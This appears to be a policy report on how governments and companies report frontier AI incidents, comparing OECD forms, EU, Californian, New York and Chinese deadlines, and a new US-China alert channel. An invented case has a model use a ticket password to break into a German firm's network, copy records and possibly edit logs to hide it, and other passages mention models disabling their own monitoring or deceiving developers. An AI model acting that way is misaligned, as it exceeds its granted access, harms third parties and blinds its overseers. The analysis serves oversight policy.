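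If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and this delays treatment, the event is an incident. If a patient dies as a result, it is a serious incident. If an engineer stops the agent before it deletes anything, the event is a hazard.

The definition of an incident is broad enough to include psychological harm, damaged reputations and copyright infringement, so training a model on somebody's novels could count as an incident before anyone has used the model. That breadth is useful for compiling statistics, but governments couldn't sensibly notify each other of every such event. The definition of a serious incident is more useful for deciding what to report. It follows the wording then proposed for the EU AI Act, though Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently.

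### The OECD's reporting form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned the definitions into a form. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including a database of AI harms and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
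- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

Anyone can fill in the form, including a user, a victim, a regulator or an employee of the developer. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are therefore all optional, since someone harmed by an automated system may not know whose model it runs on. But those are the first things a government would need to know if it wanted to warn another one. National authorities can make more fields mandatory, and they should do so for frontier models.

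The form fits frontier models poorly in other ways. The options for describing how the system relates to the incident include direct cause, contributing factor, human error and misuse. None is specific to a model that acted against its developer's instructions, so such a case would probably count as a "direct cause" along with ordinary malfunctions. One optional field is for steps to reproduce the incident, which are helpful if the problem is a biased hiring tool but dangerous if it is a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. None of the 29 fields records who may see the report.

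The form has some political support. Officials from the European Commission and the US government were among the co-chairs of the expert group that oversaw the work. But no government has to use the form, and Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national rules.

### What the press can and can't reveal

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, based on news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. One language model filters out events that look irrelevant, a larger one checks whether the rest are incidents or hazards, and another writes the summaries.

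By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD. One of the latest was a police investigation into students who had used AI to cheat in exams at a South Korean high school. The total is only a rough guide, partly because the software may count an event twice if newspapers return to it after four days. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall because journalists have moved on.

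A monitor like this misses most of what matters for frontier safety. If a model in a laboratory tries to switch off its own monitoring and an engineer catches it, newspapers won't report it unless somebody at the company talks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

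Confidential reporting can fill that gap because the developer supplies the facts, including technical details that would be unsafe to publish. But outsiders can't check what the authority received or what it did about it. A government therefore needs both, and the press-based monitor at least lets it notice when a company has failed to report something that became public.

### What companies tell one another

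The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic and Google cited in their Hiroshima reports, runs the most active confidential channel for frontier models. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participants in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

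Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the companies have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum doesn't publish how many items they shared or what changed as a result, so the claim is hard to assess. Meta joined this scheme but never filed a Hiroshima report, which suggests that some companies will tell competitors things they won't tell the public.

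This sharing differs from incident reporting. A company whose model had attacked somebody could share the flaw or capability behind the attack without mentioning the attack. The Forum also distinguishes the two, describing sharing as continuous, voluntary and mutual, and an incident report as a formal notice to an authority about a particular event. It argues that governments should keep them separate, because firms will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. The argument is sound for minor problems and near misses, which firms could easily keep to themselves, although companies also benefit from a channel that regulators can't see.

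The Forum would like to include other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. In June testimony, its director described the channel as a private one that exists alongside the Forum's published material (Meserole, 2026). No Chinese developer takes part.

### Duties to report, and their deadlines

Governments have set binding deadlines, but for different events.

| | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
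| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| | A death | AI Office | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | AI Office | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
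| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Cybersecurity incident above a set size | Provincial internet regulator | 4 hours |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no exact deadlines. Those are in the code of practice, which binds only developers who sign it. The deadline for the first report, which can be short, runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

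California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, as well as theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if nobody was hurt, which is one of the few legal duties anywhere to report a near miss involving a frontier model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

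China's deadlines are the shortest, but its rules aren't specifically about AI models. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure must report them within one hour. Separately, the generative AI measures require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities, but set no fixed deadline. Neither rule would require a report if a model tricked its developers in a laboratory and harmed no network.

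South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting one. Japan's act doesn't require incident reports.

### A break-in in Germany

An invented case shows how these duties combine. In March 2027 a large Californian developer, which has signed the EU code, is using an unreleased model as a programming assistant. On a Monday morning its engineers read the logs and find that the model used a password from a support ticket to enter a customer's network and copy design files and staff records. The customer is a German machine-tool maker with 400 employees. Nobody is hurt and the factory is still running.

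If the developer tells the customer the same day, the sequence looks like this:

| Day | Who reports to whom | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Developer to customer | It handles the customer's personal data, or their contract requires it |
| 1 | Customer to Germany's cybersecurity agency | The break-in is significant |
| 3 | Customer to a German data protection authority | The copied records put staff at risk |
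| 3 | Developer to New York | It is a critical safety incident, and the law covers the model |
| 5 | Developer to the EU's AI Office | EU law covers an unreleased model |
| 15 | Developer to California | It is a critical safety incident |

The German duties are the clearest and come from older cybersecurity and privacy laws. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2), a machinery maker of this size must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours if an incident could seriously disrupt its business or cost it a lot of money. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives it 72 hours to report the loss of staff records. But both deadlines run only from when the customer finds out. The GDPR requires the developer to tell the customer promptly if the developer was processing personal data on the customer's behalf. None of the AI laws in the table of deadlines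 requires a developer to warn the victim.

It is less clear whether the developer has to tell the AI Office by Saturday. A model breaking into a company's network sounds like what the code calls a serious cybersecurity breach. But this model is unreleased, so the AI Act's main duties may not apply to it. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The AI Office could argue that copying German employees' records does affect their rights. The developer's lawyers could reply that the company never placed the model on the market. The duty to report would be much harder to dispute if the company already sold the model in Europe.

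The break-in caused no death or injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. California therefore requires the company to report it only if the model deceived its developer, for instance by editing the logs to hide what it had done, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke in openly would not meet the definition, even though the German company would have suffered the same loss. New York's definition is nearly the same, and a developer could also argue that New York's law doesn't cover a model it uses only in California.

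If the model did edit the logs, California's Office of Emergency Services hears about it on day 15. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments. The US and Germany both belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which allows one country to send another information without being asked but doesn't require it to.

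Governments have firmer duties within the EU. When an incident affects several member states, NIS2 requires the authorities to inform the other states concerned. No similar rule requires Germany to inform Washington. Most likely, the German cybersecurity agency would learn of an intrusion from the victim, while California would not pass on what it learned about a deceptive model. Neither government would have all the facts unless the company, or an official acting voluntarily, connected the two.

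### The G7 statement of October 2026

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 and discussed this kind of problem. The French chair's statement called for members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents of frontier models. It listed risks including misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

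A footnote to the statement listed four channels that the G7 already has:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministries' track under the French presidency.

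These groups do useful work, though much of it is slow. On 27 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group issued a declaration welcoming a new list of the minimum information that an inventory of an AI system's components should contain (G7, 2026). These inventories are meant to help users spot vulnerabilities quickly. In June, G7 leaders asked for more information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

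The German break-in would concern at least two of the channels, and a similar attack on a bank would add a third. Ministers therefore considered a high-level group to coordinate the channels, including when a serious, fast-moving incident affected several fields at once, but did not create one. The statement presented the group as one of several options that members had been able to examine. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said in September that he was talking to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

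The October statement falls just short of the first stage on the five-stage scale because it is the chair's text, not one that all members adopted. It also suggested using existing work, such as the testing network and the Hiroshima reporting framework, in voluntary cooperation with developers. The Hiroshima framework covers how companies handle incidents in general, so it can't be used to share news of a particular one. Three weeks after the October statement, the six governments and ten companies that first signed the Paris Call named incident reporting as an urgent priority, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada and France were the only G7 countries among these first signatories.

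### Why companies and governments hold back

A company that reports an incident creates a record that a regulator, a customer's lawyer or a journalist may later use against it. The company may also not yet know what happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. The EU's system of a brief first notice followed by updates largely solves this problem, provided that regulators don't punish a company for an honest first guess that proves wrong.

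Even without lawyers, a company has a reason to let others do the reporting. In an example with invented numbers, ten developers each have one incident a year. A developer that writes up its incident loses 5 in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other nine gains 1. If all ten report, each gains 9 and loses 5, for a net benefit of 4. But a developer that keeps quiet while the rest report keeps the full 9. Each developer is therefore better off keeping quiet, even though they all get nothing if nobody reports.

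Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, reporting is now the better choice because it yields 4, while keeping quiet yields 0. But a developer could submit something trivial, giving up 0.5, and still receive 9. The rule would work only if somebody could judge whether a contribution was useful, which is difficult when only the contributor knows what it left out.

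Governments have further reasons to keep quiet. A report that a new model broke into a well-defended network also reveals how good the model is. If the report explains the flaw that the model used, the recipient could exploit it before anyone fixes it. Governments have some reason to fear this. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suggested a year later that the rule was probably helping Chinese state hackers. The United States has a formal process for deciding which of the flaws it discovers to disclose and which to keep for its own intelligence agencies.

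### What worked in aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation dealt with the fear of punishment by changing who receives the reports. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to fine them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine them, doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

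*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator to receive reports as one of the main design questions for AI. The aviation model would suit the near misses that California's definition leaves out. But an airline pilot who reports a personal mistake can stay anonymous because the agency has thousands of similar cases. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even with the company's name removed, an engineer at a rival firm could often guess which model a report was about.

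Aviation also has a rule that governments must notify each other of accidents, which AI lacks. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes has to notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. Their experts can take part in the investigation, which is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. China and the United States both follow this system. American investigators assisted after a Chinese Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China met its duty to notify, but three years later it had still not published the final report expected of it.

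The aviation rules are binding law, and it helps that crashes are hard to hide and airlines everywhere fly the same few types of aircraft. A break-in by an unreleased AI model is easier to hide, and outsiders are not using that model.

Congress tried to reduce the legal risk in cybersecurity with a 2015 law that protected American companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared information about threats in good faith. The protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. Security teams also label what they send with a colour code that ranges from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The code has no legal force, but people follow it because a team that leaks stops receiving warnings. The reciprocity rule works here, among specialists who deal with one another every week.

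### Common definitions, routine exchange and urgent alerts

Governments could agree on common definitions, at least for the reporting form. Using the same fields is a coordination problem, and the EU's and the OECD's definitions of a serious incident are already similar. Each government could still decide for itself when a company must report. If California received a report of a model deceiving its developer and the EU's AI Office received one of a cyber breach, both could record them under shared categories. The OECD would need to add a category for systems that evade their developers' control, and authorities would have to require a date, a country and a model name. China could use the same fields without joining an agreement, although its current rules would leave many of them blank.

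Close allies could realistically exchange incident reports as a routine, though they will probably start with summaries. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly account of the critical safety incidents reported to it. The EU's AI Office could publish something similar, and comparing the two would show whether companies were reporting the same events to both authorities. Full reports are harder to share because companies submit them in confidence and may write less if they expect a second government to read them. The United States and China are unlikely to regularly exchange information about unpublished incidents while each regards the other's gain as its own loss.

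Rivals may find it easier to send urgent alerts than to exchange information routinely, even though the alerts concern worse events. Suppose the Californian model had entered the network of a Chinese power company. The power company would have to report the intrusion within an hour, and Chinese officials would see that it came from an American company's servers. Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion, since Beijing might otherwise retaliate. Beijing would want to know how to stop the model. Both would benefit from the message, so this is closer to the coordination game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

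Governments have accepted a duty to warn each other of accidents before. The Soviet government kept silent about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Only five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The convention didn't require them to share reactor designs. An AI alert could be similarly limited. It could include what the system is doing, how to recognise it, what seems to stop it and whom to call, but leave out the model's weights, its test scores and the prompts that triggered the behaviour.

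The government receiving an alert also has to believe it. A government that had hacked a power company on purpose would say that a model had done it by accident, so the recipient might have no way to tell a false alert from a true one. Repeated contact would help, as would technical evidence that the victim could check against its own logs. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could in principle carry such messages.

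An international alert would be only as fast as the domestic reporting behind it. A company's engineers are likely to notice an incident first, and California gives the company up to 15 days to report it unless lives are in immediate danger. A government that wants to alert others within hours would have to require its developers to report sooner and to treat a break-in abroad as reportable.

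## The US and Chinese incident channel and China's own forums

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. So far the channel exists only as one sentence in each government's account of a summit, and neither government has explained when it would use it. China is also promoting its own AI forums, which are open to the many countries outside the G7.

### From Beijing to Washington

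The idea of regular talks came first, in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The United States left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system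 to China* (2026). That was sensible, because both countries can gain from warnings even if they never agree about chips.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published its list of what the two governments had agreed in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' passages on AI, each only three sentences long.

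| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
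| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout. The difference probably doesn't matter while American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if an official later took "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most powerful models, the two governments would have agreed to different things.

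The points that both texts leave open matter more. Neither government specified:

- what counts as an incident, or how serious it has to be;
- whether a government must send a warning or merely may;
- which office answers, and whether anybody is on duty at night;
- how soon a warning should follow the discovery of an incident;
- what a warning should contain, and who else may see it.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both point out the first gap. The second gap may be the most important. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism, which suggests that each side would be expected to notify the other. But the agreed phrase is "communication channel", and a government can have one for years without telling the other side anything.

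It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He mainly handle economic relations, so their offices are not the obvious ones to call if a model breaks into a power grid. The Chinese ministry separately reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An incident with a military AI system could therefore fall under either channel, and officials would have to work out during the emergency which one to use.

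### November and the Shenzhen talks

A week after the summit, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). The leaders had apparently agreed to have a channel before their officials agreed on how it would work.

Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The words "serious", "promptly" and "its models" usefully narrow the September text. A government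 would report on its own country's models, which it is best placed to know about, and wouldn't have to report every chatbot error. But Bessent gave no start date and didn't detail how either side would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* points out.

These statements also came from one government. Shi and Liu's (2026) Xinhua report on the same event, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentioned the dialogue but not the alert channel or the exchange of testing practices. The article was short and covered several speakers, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing objects. But the Chinese ministry's September list also omits the exchange of testing practices.

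Neither side has offered to slow down. Bessent made no such commitment, and Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulation to leave the United States far behind China. In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow the development of frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The dialogue therefore leaves aside the prisoner's dilemma over early release and covers warnings and testing methods, where the two governments' interests conflict less.

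Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, so it is mildly encouraging that the leaders still talked about AI.

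The next day, Bessent made the largest claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Press reports of this agreement rely on his remarks, which give only the American side. Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" when he visited the White House in September, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

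Bessent's description leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as ruling out autonomy only "for major military actions", but he also said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision. Under the narrower version, an air-defence system could still fire at an incoming missile by itself. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

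An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House wrote that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments could hold Washington to that written statement more easily than to a television interview.

The September texts promised another exchange in or by November, but didn't specify whether a conversation between the presidents would count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

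### Why some crisis lines worked

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a pair of teleprinter circuits. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the direct link in June 1963, and it was running by the end of August.

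The 1963 memorandum settled most of the details that the 2026 texts leave open. It specified the cable route and equipment, and required each government to keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to improvise a translation. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would quickly notice if the link failed.

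The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. An alert about an AI incident could similarly keep one government from misreading the other's actions.

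The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and some ships had collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to keep a safe distance while spying on them, and to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met regularly to review the past year's incidents, and they could complain through naval attachés without involving the press. American officials reported that serious incidents became rarer.

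The sea agreement had no court or penalties, but a breach was easy to see, and the other navy could respond in kind the same day. Captains on both sides also wanted to avoid a collision. The rules worked partly because they covered specific manoeuvres, so officers could discuss a complaint without first arguing about the Cold War.

Lines of communication between the United States and China have a worse record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. A telephone link between the two defence ministries opened in 2008. But in August 2022 China suspended several military talks over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from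 his American counterpart. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

| | What it was for | Who answered | Regular use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington–Moscow link, 1963 | Emergencies between leaders | Operators on duty at all hours | Hourly tests |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Named manoeuvres by ships and aircraft | Crews at sea, then naval attachés | Regular review meetings |
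| US–China defence link, 2008 | Calls between defence officials | Officials, if both sides accepted the call | Interrupted by political disputes |
| AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents", undefined | Not specified | Not specified |

In 2023, Beijing said that Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. It was treating contact as something that depended on good relations, so better telephones would not have solved the problem. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. In their view, the lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, which China wants them to stop doing.

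That objection has less force for AI. Developers in both countries build models that could break into the other's networks, so a warning system protects both. The habit of breaking off contact after a quarrel is a bigger threat to the AI channel. A future dispute over Taiwan or chips could close it just when an incident would be easiest to misread.

Copying the Incidents at Sea rules hasn't been enough either. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and a year later they added rules for the air. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights. Despite the shared rules, the two sides disagreed about whether the American aircraft should be there at all, whereas Soviet and American captains had mostly accepted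 each other's presence on the high seas.

Regular contact would help with some of this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that US and Chinese officials need to talk routinely. Officials who exchange a test message every week know their counterparts and are more likely to respond in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

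### China's plan for the rest of the world

In October 2023, twelve days before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, Xi launched China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for a larger voice for developing countries and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American chip controls and the alliances behind them.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern the spread of AI, including computing infrastructure, open-source models, data, and training for people in poorer countries. One point covers safety and calls for risk assessment, systems for testing models, and sharing information about threats, all of which are also in the Hiroshima code. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted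 it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

The G7 and China are trying to solve different problems. The G7's Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop advanced AI, and it mostly covers risks. China's plan is mainly for governments that want access to AI and worry about being left behind. Governments of countries with no frontier developers may well find China's plan more useful. The plan also suits China, whose companies release the weights of strong models for free and want the world to build on them. It is separate from Chinese developers' voluntary commitments and adds no duties to them.

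China's strongest argument is that most countries have no part in writing the rules. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none, though they will use the same models and suffer from the same failures.

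Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. United Nations (2026) described it as a platform for all governments. Every government has an equal seat, and developing countries take part with full standing and "not as observers", as IT-Online put it. That summer's meetings also showed the United States and China moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

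G7 governments can reasonably reply that small groups of similar countries can do things that nearly 200 governments can't. They agreed on the Hiroshima code in five months. Allies can also exchange secret test questions, and they don't have to settle whether criticism of a ruling party is a safety risk. Washington goes further and resists global rules altogether. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

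The two arguments apply to different tasks. Only a few governments can test frontier models well, so a small group can make progress on testing methods without most of the world. Incident warnings need to reach many more governments, because a runaway agent could hit a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Lyon. The G7's weakness is that its members are politically alike, but countries outside that political group can also build frontier models. China's forums can't produce common practice among frontier developers unless the United States takes part, however many other governments join.

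### What a bilateral channel can add

The channel can't replace plurilateral soft law because it connects only two governments and doesn't bind developers. The EU, the only one of the three main rivals with detailed binding rules on frontier safety, isn't part of the channel. If an American model broke into networks in both China and France, Washington could use the new channel to warn Beijing but would have to warn Paris some other way.

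The US and Chinese incident channel could supply the link to China that the G7's work lacks. This is fairly plausible for urgent alerts, since both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States could pass a Chinese warning on to the G7's cybersecurity agencies, and could tell China about an incident that a European ally had found. Both steps would be voluntary, and China might warn the United States less often if it expected the warnings to be shared with the other six G7 members.

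The link for testing is weaker. The United States belongs to the network of testing institutes and also expects to exchange testing practices with China, so it could pass methods between the two. But it has described the network's purpose partly as countering authoritarian influence, which makes the United States an awkward go-between. China can already read the network's guide, so the exchange would add most if Chinese and American institutes both described how they test for dangerous capabilities.

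The G7 and OECD could help the channel in return. American and Chinese officials need a definition of a serious incident, and they could adapt the OECD's without agreeing on anything else. They would have to narrow it considerably, because it covers matters such as copyright disputes that don't warrant using an emergency line.

A bilateral channel could also weaken the wider efforts. Washington could argue that it already talks to the only rival that matters, and Beijing might prefer recognition as an equal to joining a forum led by others. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Sedensky that a notification mechanism would set a precedent that other countries may follow. That would be a good result, but so far the mechanism has only been announced.

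On the five-stage scale, the dialogue and the channel have just about reached the first stage, because both governments published nearly the same words about them. The exchange of testing practices and the understanding on military AI haven't, because the evidence for both is mainly Bessent's remarks. Each government could help move the channel further without another summit by naming an office that answers at all hours, sending a weekly test message, and listing three or four events that call for an alert, beginning with a model that has entered the other country's critical infrastructure without anyone's orders.

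## From the Evian summit to the Paris Call and Britain's G20 plan

While the United States was opening a channel to China, it was arguing with its allies over who may use American models. In June 2026, days before the G7 summit at Evian in France, the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Allied governments have since written two joint texts on controlling frontier AI, which neither the United States nor China has signed. Britain wants the G20 to produce a third in 2027.

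### Evian and the cut-off

The American order relied on export controls, which legally limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) describes the order as a directive to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationalities as well as their locations. This may be why the models went offline. The company said it did not believe the restrictions were warranted, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

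Five days after the models went offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American leadership on AI when company heads addressed the G7. Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but criticised the cut-off as a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

Both halves of Macron's response are reasonable. Holding back a dangerous model is roughly what companies promised at Seoul, and here a government had done it. But nationality is a poor guide to risk. A rule based on it would allow an American criminal to use the model but not a German hospital looking for security flaws in its own network.

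At Evian, the G7 leaders asked for more information sharing with banks. This may help the banks prepare for attacks, but it doesn't give any ally a right to use the models.

An obvious compromise is to exempt "trusted partners", allies whose companies could keep using a restricted model if they guarded it properly. This would suit those allies, but the US government would still choose the list of partners and could change it, so an ally might hesitate to fine an American developer under its own AI law. The governments left off the list, probably including India and Brazil, would have more reason to see frontier safety as an excuse for keeping them behind.

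### How dependence divides the allies

Allies that depend on American models have to decide whether to stay close to Washington, build their own models, or press for common rules. Most are trying some mix of these, in different proportions.

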